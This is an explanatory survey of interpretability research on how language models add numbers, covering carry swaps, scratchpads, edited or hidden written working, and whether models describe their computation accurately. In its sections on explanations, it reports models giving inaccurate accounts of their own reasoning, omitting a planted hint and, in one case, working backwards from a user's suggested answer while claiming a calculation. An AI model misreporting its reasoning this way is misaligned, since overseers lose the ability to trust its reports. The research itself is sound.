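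### Swapping the carry

Swapping the carry can show whether it is only a by-product. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, made this one of their standard tests. One of their examples takes 17 + 25 = 42, which has a carry, and copies part of the network's activity from 30 + 47 = 77, which has none. The result depends on what the copied part contains:

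| What the copied activity contains | Answer to 17 + 25 |
| --- | --- |
| Only the carry | 32 |
| Only the tens digit of the answer | 72 |
| The carry and the units digit of the answer | 37 |
| The whole answer | 77 |
| Nothing the model uses | 42 |

Only 32 counts as a success. The first two rows matter most for the by-product objection. Because the carry affects only the tens digit, a part of the network that distinguishes sums with a carry from sums without one might instead be responding to the size of the answer or its tens digit. Copying that part would change the answer, but not to 32.

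The researchers used several methods to search for the right part. Some of these methods learned from examples which part to swap, and could therefore look specifically for anything that behaved like a carry. They used only sums that the model got right. These are the shares of swaps that gave the predicted answer, in the best layer for each method:

| Search method | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 2B |
| --- | --- | --- |
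| Learns new directions in the activity to swap | 65% | 35% |
| Selects from the network's existing units | 58% | 43% |
| Selects from the main directions of variation | 56% | 44% |
| Selects from features found by a separate network | 55% | 44% |

The first method worked much better on multiple-choice science questions than on the carry. Swapping the position of the correct option in the list gave the predicted result up to 84% of the time in Llama and 88% in Gemma, and swapping the answer itself did so up to 99% and 94% of the time. So the method can find a clear internal quantity when a model has one, but it didn't find an equally clear carry.

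The result for Llama is still some evidence that its activity contains something that works like a carry. A model that only estimated the size of the whole sum should rarely give exactly 32, and Llama's success rate of 65% would be hard to explain if the carry were only a by-product. But the swap fails on a third of sums or more, which suggests that the carry isn't the single, separate quantity that it is in the column method. Llama might use a carry on some sums and not on others, or store it mixed up with the size of the numbers. Gemma got only 65% of additions right without any swap, so its lower figures may reflect the limits of a small model more than how models in general handle the carry.

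Dalton's carry swaps in Olmo-3 worked much less often than either. Low success rates like these could also come from searching too narrowly. Mueller and colleagues changed one layer and one text position at a time. If a large model keeps its carry in several places, changing one of them could have little effect, as when researchers swapped only one head in the small subtraction network.

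## Whether the written column work determines the answer

If a large language model writes out its column sums and carries before it answers, an experimenter can edit one of them and see what happens to the answer. This is easier than testing a carry inside the model, which is hard to find and harder to change.

### Needed, used and followed

Written working could matter to the answer in several ways:

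- The model needs the working if it gets the sum wrong without it.
- The model uses the working if changing it changes the answer.
- The model follows the working exactly if it always gives the answer that the written steps lead to, even when one of them is wrong.

A model may use its written steps even when it could get the answer without them, just as a person who can add 36 and 59 mentally might still read the answer off the page. It may also need the steps but not follow them exactly, if it corrects mistakes in them.

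In columns, 2746 + 1385 looks like this:

| Column | Digits | Carry in | Total | Write | Carry out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Units | 6 and 5 | 0 | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| Tens | 4 and 8 | 1 | 13 | 3 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 7 and 3 | 1 | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| Thousands | 2 and 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Suppose an experimenter stops the model after the tens column, changes the carry into the hundreds from 1 to 0 and lets the model continue. The hundreds then add up to 10 instead of 11, so a model that follows its working writes 0 there, still carries 1 into the thousands and answers 4031. A model that computes the sum separately from its working answers 4131.

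An answer of 4031 would be strong evidence that the written work determines the answer, because a model is unlikely to get that number any other way. An answer of 4131 would be harder to interpret. The edited line would read something like "4 + 8 + 1 = 13, write 3, carry 0", and the 13 still shows that the carry should be 1. A model that corrected the carry for this reason would be using its written work without following it exactly. The model could also find the carry from the question, because 4 + 8 is more than 9 whatever the units are.

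Most published experiments make cruder changes than this one, such as removing the written work, putting errors into the examples a model learns from, or hiding whole lines.

### Models that needed a scratchpad

In 2021, large language models such as GPT-3 had trouble adding numbers of more than three digits. Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, thought this was partly because the models had to do everything in one forward pass. They trained models to write out the column method first in a scratchpad. For 29 + 57 it looked like this:

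| Line of the scratchpad | What it records |
| --- | --- |
| 2 9 + 5 7 , C: 0 | Nothing added yet, no carry |
| 2 + 5 , 6 C: 1 | 9 + 7 = 16, so write 6 and carry 1 |
| , 8 6 C: 0 | 2 + 5 + 1 = 8, no carry |
| 0 8 6 | The digits of the answer |

In one experiment, pretrained models with 2 million to 1 billion parameters received further training on 100,000 sums of numbers with up to 8 digits. Above a certain size, the models learned to add if the training text included scratchpads, which show the written column work. Without scratchpads, even the largest model failed. On numbers of 9 and 10 digits, longer than any in training, the models with scratchpads improved steadily with size, while the others failed completely.

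Nye and colleagues give several reasons why a scratchpad should help. The model can take more steps on longer sums, and it can look back at a written carry instead of storing it internally. Writing a digit also forces a definite choice, so small internal errors are less likely to build up.

These models needed their scratchpads, but the comparison doesn't show that they followed each step. The last line of the scratchpad already contains the whole answer, so the model only has to copy it. A test of accuracy alone can't show how the model produced that line.

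Newer models need written working only for longer sums. Even Olmo-3 7B, which is fairly small, answers nearly all two-digit sums correctly without it.

### Errors in the worked examples

A model can also learn a written method from examples in its prompt, with no further training. Zhou, Nova and colleagues tried this with Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, in *Teaching Algorithmic Reasoning via In-context Learning* (2022). They gave it three worked sums with answers of up to 5 digits, then tested it on sums with answers of up to 19 digits.

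Short scratchpads like those of Nye and colleagues worked very badly as examples. Zhou and colleagues think this is because they leave the rule for carrying ambiguous. In 182 + 376, for example, the units column carries nothing and the tens column carries a 1, which would also fit a rule that the tens column always carries. When the examples explained every step, including how to work out each carry, the model was nearly perfect at every length. Most of its remaining mistakes came in the early steps, when it still had many digits to copy from one line to the next.

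Researchers tested whether the model was following the column method by changing one digit in the calculation lines of the worked examples, so that a line might read "6 + 2 + 0 = 11" instead of "6 + 5 + 0 = 11". Accuracy fell slightly when only a few lines had such errors, and to nearly zero when every line had one.

The test shows that Codex learned its method from the prompt, rather than just copying the layout of the examples and filling it in with arithmetic it already knew. But the test put the errors in the examples, not in Codex's own working on a new sum, so it doesn't show that each answer depends on each written step.

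Zhou and colleagues also report that whenever the final answer was right, all the written steps were right too. If the model had computed its answers separately from the steps, we would expect it to sometimes make a mistake in a step and still answer correctly. This is good evidence that the steps affected the answer, although a model that is nearly always right makes few mistakes with which to test this.

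### Training on random carries

In *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023), Lee, Lee and colleagues trained networks of about 10.6 million parameters from scratch on sums of numbers with up to three digits. One of their formats gave the answer digit and the carry for each column. For 128 + 367, it listed 5 with a carry of 1, then 9 with no carry, then 4 with no carry, and finally 495. Networks trained this way got every test sum right after 2,000 examples. Networks trained on a more detailed scratchpad needed only 1,000, while those trained on sums with just the final answer never reached 100%.

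They then replaced the column digits, the carries or both with random ones throughout the training text and left the final answers correct. The networks needed more examples but still reached full accuracy.

Random working can't determine a correct answer, so these networks must have computed the sum some other way. Networks trained on sums without working never reached perfect accuracy, so even meaningless working may have helped, perhaps by allowing extra forward passes before the answer. But the formats also differed slightly, for example in the spacing of the digits, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the working.

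The experiment shows that training can produce a model whose written working is unrelated to its answer, but not that this is common. Most worked sums that people write are correct, so a language model trained on them has many chances to learn that the working is a good guide to the answer.

Lee and colleagues also altered digits of the answer as the network wrote it. Some networks had learned to write their answers from right to left, as in the column method. When the researchers replaced the first two digits of such a network's answer with random ones, it got the next digit right 81% of the time and otherwise missed by exactly one, as a wrong carry would cause. The network seems to have added the column correctly and worked out the carry partly from the answer digits already written, which usually show whether a column produced a carry.

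After the same change to the first two digits, networks that wrote their answers in the usual order got the units digit right only half the time, although the units digit of a sum doesn't depend on any other column. These networks were using what they had written, but not in the way the column method requires.

### Cutting the working short

A chain of thought is the step-by-step text a model writes before its answer. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model's answers depended on this text. They mainly used a 175-billion-parameter model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In some tests, they cut the reasoning off early and asked for an answer. In others, a second model wrote a mistake into one sentence and the first model continued from there.

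The reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of fairly easy science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems. In one algebra problem, the model had to find 24% of 30%, which is 7.2%. When a mistake inserted into the reasoning changed the 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not one of the options, and chose 4.67%, although 7.2% was also an option.

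They also replaced the reasoning with rows of dots to see whether extra forward passes were enough, but the dots didn't improve accuracy. However, this model had not been trained on such text, whereas Lee and colleagues trained their networks on the random working.

Lanham and colleagues gave models of several sizes sums of 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers with two or three digits each, and counted how often a model gave the same answer with and without working. They didn't cut short or alter any working for plain addition. Larger models gave the same answer more often, and so did any given model on easier sums. Lanham and colleagues take this as a sign that on easy sums the model has, in effect, already found the answer before it writes the working.

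This test can only show whether a model needs its written work. A model that gets 99% of sums right both with and without it will give the same answer at least 98% of the time, whether or not it uses what it writes.

The written work also wasn't always in columns. One printed example adds 264 and 964 by computing 264 + 900 = 1164 and then 1164 + 64 = 1228. This is close to the methods that children invent, and it has no separate carry to alter.

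### Accuracy with and without working in Olmo-3

Dalton applied tests like these to plain addition in Olmo-3 7B. The preprint has a single author and covers one family of models, but it is the most detailed set of experiments on written addition so far. It compares three versions of the model. The early version was trained on example responses, the middle version was also trained on pairs of responses that a judge model had ranked, and the final version also went through reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

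Dalton gave each version 128 sums each with operands of two, four and six digits. The model had to answer every sum once with only the answer and once step by step. Some responses ran on until they hit a limit of 2,048 tokens, so the comparison includes only sums for which both responses finished:

| Version | Sums compared | Correct with no working | Correct with working | Change in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
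| Early | 383 | 79.1% | 84.1% | +5.0 |
| Middle | 312 | 83.3% | 80.8% | −2.6 |
| Final | 291 | 86.9% | 93.1% | +6.2 |

Only the final version's gain was statistically significant. On the 290 sums that both the early and the final version finished, the early version gained 2.4 points and the final version gained 6.2. That difference could easily be chance, so these results don't show that the last phase of training made the written work more helpful.

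The table also overstates how well the final version answers without working. That version often failed to finish long sums, so Dalton could include only 63 of its 128 six-digit sums, and those were probably easier than average. On the 290 sums shared by both versions, the early version got 86.6% right without working and the final version got 86.9%. Later training seems to have hardly affected the accuracy of direct answers.

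Working also did some harm. It corrected 32 of the final version's wrong answers but spoiled 14 that had been right.

Accuracy depended more on the length of the numbers than on the version. All three versions got about 98% or more of two-digit sums right, counting both kinds of response, so written working could hardly improve their accuracy. On six-digit sums, they got between 60% and 73% right.

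### Giving a model someone else's working

When Dalton swapped written working between the versions, all three did best with the final version's text. A further test, on 100 sums with two or four digits, also measured how well the models did with no working:

| Version that answers | No working | Early version's working | Final version's working |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 99% | 89% | 96% |
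| Final | 98% | 91% | 95% |

On these short sums, both versions did worse when given finished working than when given none, even when they had generated the working themselves.

For ten of the sums, the early version's working led to a wrong answer, although both versions could answer correctly without it. When given this working, the early version repeated the wrong answer for all ten sums, while the final version repeated it for seven and answered the other three correctly. This is the clearest evidence that a model can use working it doesn't need. People can often reject a wrong answer because it is far too large or small, or because it breaks the odd-even rule, but the early version did not reject any of these ten.

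Completed column work usually states the sum near the end, so the models might only have copied it. Dalton leaves open whether they calculate from the text, check it or pick out the answer.

The models were much less accurate with unfinished working than with none. When Dalton cut the working off two-thirds of the way through and asked for the answer, accuracy fell to between 17% and 22%. The pattern was similar for four- and six-digit sums. The models could often answer correctly with no working, did badly when they had only the first few steps, and recovered as the working neared completion.

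Dalton warns that a model stopped partway through the written work may still have the full answer. The half-finished calculation may just make it more likely to give a partial result. For example, a model that has just written the units and tens of 2746 + 1385 might answer 31. Someone interrupted halfway through a column sum would also have only part of the answer on the page, but would probably know it was unfinished.

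### Hiding a carry from the model

Another way to test a line of working is to leave it in the text but stop the model from looking back at it, which Dalton did by blocking attention to the line at every layer. In one experiment, all three versions continued from the same working, which the final version had written for four-digit additions, with different lines hidden.

Hiding only the line that applies a carry, such as "7 + 3 + 1 (carry) = 11", changed the digit in that column hardly more often than hiding a random line. Dalton thought the model might be recovering the carry from the line before it, such as "4 + 8 + 1 = 13, write 3, carry 1". Hiding both lines did much more damage to the final answers:

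| What the model could not look back at | Early | Middle | Final |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing hidden | 92.9% | 78.6% | 92.9% |
| A random pair of lines | 89.3% | 71.4% | 78.6% |
| The lines that produce and apply one carry | 57.1% | 60.7% | 53.6% |

Dalton mainly measured how often the digit in the affected column changed. By that measure, only the final version was clearly more sensitive to the carry lines than to random pairs. The early version showed a difference in the same direction, but it was within the range of chance. Dalton selected 51 sums for this experiment, but the percentages in the table are all multiples of 1/28, so they may come from only 28 of those sums.

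Besides affecting the carry, hiding the lines changed digits in other columns, and more responses from the middle and final versions failed to finish. This is not surprising, because the hidden lines also record digits of the answer, such as the tens digit in "write 3".

Dalton also hid lines one at a time in fixed text and measured how much the model's predictions changed for each later line. The effect on the next line was about 65 to 70 times larger than the effect 11 or more lines later. We would expect this from the column method, where each step needs the carry from the previous step.

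Lines that applied a carry or split the numbers into digits affected the middle and final versions more than the early one. Lines that repeated the question had little effect on any version. Depending on its carry lines did not make the middle version more accurate, so a model can rely heavily on written work that isn't very good.

In subtraction, the lines about borrowing didn't stand out as much between versions, so this pattern may be partly specific to addition.

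### Changing the carry inside while the text stays the same

Dalton tried to swap the carry inside the model while it was writing out its working. Even the best method, which learned which part of the activity to swap, gave the predicted answer for at most 12.5% of test pairs, although that part made up about half of the activity vector at one position. Pushing the activity in the direction that a probe used to read the carry had no more effect than pushing it in random directions.

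The written text may help explain these failures. In the experiment with learned swaps, the working stated the carry just before the model had to use it, and the swap left that sentence unchanged, so later layers or later tokens could have read the carry from it again. The swaps by Mueller and colleagues, which worked up to 65% of the time in Llama 3.1 8B, were on sums with no written carry. But the models and methods also differed, so the written carry may not explain the difference.

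Dalton used a tool that translates the activity of a middle layer into likely next tokens, and applied it to the line "6 + 8 + 1 = 15". Just before the 15, the tool showed 14 as more likely than 15 in every version. The network might therefore add the two digits first and the written carry afterwards, as a person would. But this is one chosen example, and the tool is only approximate.

### Working that continues after the answer has settled

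Recent reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer, often keep writing after their answer has stopped changing. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes on two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. On easy questions that mainly need recall, the probes could identify the final answer long before the text revealed it. Stopping at that point saved up to 80% of the tokens with similar accuracy, but on hard science questions, stopping early saved at most 30%.

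Neither set of questions tests addition, but short sums are more like the easy questions. A model that can give 95 at once for 36 + 59 may well have the answer before it writes "6 + 9 = 15".

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, came closer to testing written calculation, using competition mathematics among other tasks. They cut off each chain of thought after each sentence in turn and asked for the answer. Confidence in the final answer usually jumped at a single sentence. The jump came between 43% and 68% of the way through the text for gpt-oss-20b, depending on the task, and between 13% and 23% for a Gemma 4 model.

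They then changed 20% of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's working by up to 5 in either direction. The model kept its answer 95% of the time when the changes came after the jump, but only 61% of the time when they came before it. So the answer depended heavily on the numbers in the earlier working. The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because the test of the earlier numbers also deleted all the later text, where a correct number might have appeared again.

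Scalena and colleagues excluded every problem that the model could solve without reasoning, which would rule out most short sums. For longer sums in columns, we would expect the answer to settle late, because the leftmost digit is worked out last. Consistent with this, Dalton found that on four- and six-digit sums, the right answer had settled in at most 19% of cases halfway through the working and in at most 44% after 80% of it.

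Some tests of this kind include only problems that the model got right. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), which corrupts steps in arithmetic word problems and other tasks, uses this rule to avoid confusing bad reasoning with plain failure. But the rule would also exclude cases like Dalton's ten sums, in which the written working led the model to a wrong answer when it could have given the right one without it.

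### Short sums, long sums and training

For sums of one or two digits, the written work usually doesn't determine the answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku got all 10,000 two-digit sums right in a single forward pass, so writing out columns could not have made it more accurate on them. But if the written work contains a mistake, the model may repeat the mistake instead of giving the answer it would have reached directly.

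A model the size of Olmo-3 7B can already do most four- to six-digit sums without writing out the steps. Writing them out corrects some of its errors and introduces others.

For very long sums, a model must do much of the computation in its written work. A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, and direct answers become unreliable by about 20 digits, yet the two best models in *Sketchpad* got most 1,000-digit sums right when they reasoned before answering. That test scored only the answers, so we don't know whether those models worked in single columns or in larger blocks. Either way, the network still has to solve each small sum internally, perhaps by combining a rough estimate with an exact last digit. The written text then determines how the results are combined, much as it does for a person who knows 6 + 9 by heart and uses columns for the rest.

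Training also affects how much the written working matters. A small network trained on random carries learns to add without them. Codex, given detailed examples, copied their errors as well as their method. Olmo-3's training left it dependent on the usual order of digits. When Dalton asked for the answer from right to left, accuracy fell from 82% to 23% for the early version and from 86% to 57% for the final one. The two orders were tested on different sums, but that can hardly explain such large drops. People adding in columns find the digits from right to left, and the small networks of Lee and colleagues learned to give answers in that order more easily than in the usual one.

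Changing one written carry in sums of different lengths would test these conclusions more directly, but some false carries are easier to spot than others. In 2746 + 1385, a model can spot a false carry into the hundreds from the tens digits alone, because 4 and 8 add up to more than 9. In 2746 + 1355 = 4101, the tens digits add up to 9, so the carry into the hundreds also depends on the units. If that carry is changed to 0, the working leads to 4001. A model that answered 4131 to the first sum and 4001 to the second would be relying on the written carry only where it couldn't easily check it.

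## Whether models can describe how they added

Unlike working written before the answer, an explanation that a model gives afterward can't affect the answer, so the only question here is whether the explanation is accurate.

### Claude's description of 36 + 59

After Claude 3.5 Haiku answered that 36 + 59 is 95, Lindsey and colleagues asked it to explain briefly how it got that. It replied that 6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1, then 3 + 5 + 1 = 9. They traced the 95 in this conversation and found the same features as when the model was given the sum alone, with one path estimating the size of the answer and another finding its last digit. Claude's explanation named the right pair of last digits, but it described a carry that doesn't appear in the trace and left out the estimate. Someone who knew only the question and the answer could have written the same explanation.

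The trace covers only the computation that produced 95. Claude wrote its explanation in later forward passes, with 36, 59 and 95 all in the text, so it could have worked through the columns afresh without any record of how it had added. Such a record does exist, because attention can still draw on the internal activity from the position where the model computed 95, but the trace doesn't show whether the explanation used it. A person's working memory loses the steps of a sum within seconds, so in this respect the model is better placed than a person to report what it did.

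### Learning to add and learning to explain

Lindsey and colleagues think Claude learned to explain sums by imitating people's explanations, and learned separately how to add. Ordinary training never compares the explanation with how the network got the answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, says that Claude "seems to be unaware" of its own strategies.

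If this is right, Claude's description is very weak evidence of how it adds. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model adding in columns would describe the column method 99% of the time, and a model adding some other way would describe it 95% of the time. Someone who thought the two equally likely should raise the probability that Claude adds in columns only from 50% to 51% after reading the description.

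A model's description of the two parallel paths would have been much stronger evidence in 2024 than it is now, because no one had yet published an account for the model to copy. Newer models may well have Anthropic's findings in their training text, so they could claim to estimate the size of a sum and find its last digit separately just because people have written that language models do. Researchers who ask a newer model how it adds would have to check its answer against its internal activity.

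Nobody appears to have published such a check on a newer model. The 2026 studies of addition either look inside models without asking them how they added, or examine the steps they write before answering, as Dalton does.

### How much one exchange can show

The evidence comes from one small model and a handful of prompts. A model can also explain itself differently each time someone asks, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes in a general critique of such explanations. Asking Claude the same question a hundred times for several kinds of sum would show whether its description changes.

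It is also possible that Claude took the question as a request for a method. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) argues that people who ask "why did you say that?" usually want reasons that make the answer make sense, not a list of internal activations. By that standard Claude gave a good reply, because adding the columns shows that 95 is right. A teacher who asks a pupil "how did you get that?" often wants such reasons too.

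This is a fair point about the wording, but Claude replied in the first person and the past tense that it had added the ones and carried the 1, which most readers would take as a claim about what happened. A better test would tell the model that the question is about what its network did, not about how to do the sum, and that "I don't know" is an acceptable answer. If Claude then said it didn't know, it had probably taken the first question to be about how to do the sum. If it still described adding in columns, the wording would be a poor explanation for its first reply.

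The trace could also be misleading, because it is incomplete and Anthropic says some of what it shows may be an artifact of the tools. Others have found signs of a carry in Olmo-3 and Llama 3.1 8B, so Claude might also have one that the researchers didn't see.

But Claude's description would be accurate only if the answer depended on that carry, and the experiments that reversed Claude's features suggest that Claude makes a separate estimate. I think a hidden carry would more likely exist alongside the two known paths than replace them, so the description would be incomplete instead of simply wrong.

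The same description could be more accurate for another model, Qwen3-4B. Wen and colleagues found that it seems to combine a fairly accurate total for each column with a noisier carry. If Qwen3-4B described its method as adding each column and then adding the carry, the description would be roughly right, except about where the carry comes from. But it would be right only by luck if the model produced it just because people describe addition that way.

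### Explanations that leave out the cause

Most research on whether models explain themselves accurately uses questions other than sums, because an experimenter can plant something that influences the answer and check whether the model mentions it. Dalton cites two such studies. Turpin and colleagues (2023) found that a hint could change a model's answer without the model mentioning the hint in its reasoning, and Chen and colleagues (2025) found the same in models trained to reason at length. The models in both studies wrote their reasoning before they answered.

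An experiment closer to the exchange with Claude asked models to explain their answers after giving them. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, gave models 2,116 multiple-choice questions twice, once unchanged and once after a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. With that sentence added, three small open models chose the wrong option between 86% and 90% of the time, up from about 22%. When asked why they had chosen it, three of the four models in the study mentioned the expert in at most 1.8% of cases, and the fourth did so in 6.4%.

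A model may have had access to the cause of its answer even if its explanation omits the expert. When generating the explanation, it might have ignored the expert's opinion or used it without mentioning it. Eftekharizadeh examined the models' internal activity to find out which, and the results show that such a search can easily mislead. In one model, a direction in the internal activity predicted very accurately which option the expert had named (R² = 0.95), and changing the activity along that direction affected the explanation. But a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels produced 61% to 76% of that effect. One model passed a test of this kind, but the changes being compared differed in size. Eftekharizadeh concludes that the question is still open.

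Researchers doing a similar search on Claude would have to change how the model got 95 and see whether its explanation changed to match. Finding that the feature for 6 + 9 was active while Claude wrote the explanation would not be enough, because the explanation contains "6 + 9" and we would expect that feature to be active anyway.

The models in these experiments left out something that had happened, while Claude, in explaining its sum, also described a step that probably hadn't. Anthropic reports something similar for harder calculations. When asked for the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes claimed to have done a calculation that left no sign in the trace. In one case the last step was to multiply the cosine by 5, and the user had suggested that the final answer was 4. Claude worked backwards from the 4 and gave the cosine as 0.8.

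Claude did not need to work backwards from its answer to explain 36 + 59, because column addition does give 95. Explaining a wrong answer would be a harder test. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the features for the 6, Claude answered 98. Correct column addition would still give 95, so if someone then asked how it got 98, Claude would have to notice the mistake, change a step to fit the answer, or describe a different method.

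### Internal states that a model can report

Models may still have some access to their own activity. Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), looked for the internal states that a model is ready to put into words. For each layer, they estimated how a small change in the residual stream would alter the model's tendency to produce each token, now or later in the text. They averaged this over 1,000 passages to capture what the model could talk about in general, rather than only what came next in one passage.

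One study found that a model can report only a small set of its internal states, while much more of its processing is unavailable for report. When researchers suppressed the reportable states, the model could still write fluently and understand its input, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. When they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, these states included "halfway" and "done", although neither word was in the prompt or the reply. So the model had some record of its progress that it could in principle have reported.

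We don't know whether Claude can report the steps it uses for a sum like 36 + 59. If the two paths belong to the larger, unreportable part, Claude couldn't describe them however carefully someone asked, and it would describe the column method instead. This is close to Ericsson and Simon's account of people, who can report what passes through working memory and have to infer the rest. But the tool finds only concepts that are a single token, such as "halfway", so it could easily miss "near 92" and "ends in 5" even if the model could report them. A carry or a column total of 15 would be easier to find.

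In other experiments, researchers insert a concept into a model's activity and ask the model whether it notices anything. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that models have a limited ability to do this, and suggests that it may come from several narrow mechanisms, one of which might simply detect that something is unusual. But *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) reports that models often mistake an oddity in the prompt for an inserted thought, as we would expect if they respond to anything irregular. An ordinary sum contains nothing irregular, so even a model that does well on these tests might be unable to describe how it got 95. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which tested eight open models, likewise notes that reporting a change imposed from outside is only indirect evidence about ordinary computation.

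### Training models to describe themselves

Ordinary training doesn't reward models for describing their own computation accurately, so another approach is to add training that does. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), Li and colleagues used interpretability tools to find out what a model's features represent, how its internal activity affects its output and which parts of the input influence the answer. They then trained models to describe these things in words. A model trained to explain itself generally did better than a different model trained to explain it.

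This comparison adapts Nisbett and Wilson's test with onlookers to language models. If another model can describe how Claude adds as well as Claude can, Claude's description doesn't depend on access to its own activity. *Can LLMs Introspect?* applies the same reasoning to earlier tests in which models classified their own states. The right answers were largely predictable from the input alone, and once the researchers removed that link, the models did no better than a baseline.

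Li and colleagues' result suggests that training could improve a model's description of how it adds, but sums would be a difficult case. Researchers could trace some of the 10,000 two-digit sums, train the model on descriptions of those traces and test it on the rest. If every sum uses the same two paths, though, the model could learn to give the same description each time without any access to its own activity. Researchers would have to include sums that the model solves in other ways, such as 3 + 4, which it recalls from memory, and check that its description changes with the method. The model would also learn any mistakes in the traces.

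Training a model to explain itself could also change the process it is meant to explain. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state certain ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted it, and removing the related internal states mostly undid the improvement. The experiment didn't involve arithmetic, but a model trained to say that it adds in columns might start to add a little more like that, making the description more accurate in a way its trainers hadn't intended.

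Asking models for better explanations is not enough to make the explanations accurate. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models explained a decision by editing the input so that the decision would change, which is easy to check by running the model on the edited input. Larger models did this more accurately. Prompts that guided the models with rationales produced edits that looked more like human reasoning but changed the models' decisions less reliably. Similarly, a model that says it added by the column method may be giving the explanation people find most natural rather than an accurate one.

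Asking a model how its answer would change if one of the numbers changed wouldn't reveal how it adds. If Claude were adding 36 and 59, it could correctly say that changing 36 to 37 would change the answer to 96, whether it adds in columns or by two parallel paths.

### Compared with people's reports

People also sometimes describe the method they learned instead of the one they used. For a short while after their solution times suggested they had found a shortcut, Siegler and Stern's second-graders still said they were calculating. So "I carried the 1" is weak evidence of how the sum was done, whether an adult or Claude says it.

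A child who changes method usually reports the new one within a few trials, while nothing in ordinary training would bring Claude's description closer to its method. People's descriptions also vary from sum to sum. When people use slow, multi-step methods, the method they report often fits the time they took, as Siegler found with children who counted up from one of the numbers.

Response time offers no such check on a model's direct answers, because every forward pass goes through the same number of layers. If Claude said it had counted on from 59 to reach 95, the time it took wouldn't show whether that was true. Researchers have to look at its internal activity or its mistakes instead. Claude 3.5 Haiku made no mistakes on two-digit sums, but models make plenty on longer ones. If a model says it adds in columns but often carries a 1 from a column that comes to only 9, it probably adds some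 other way.
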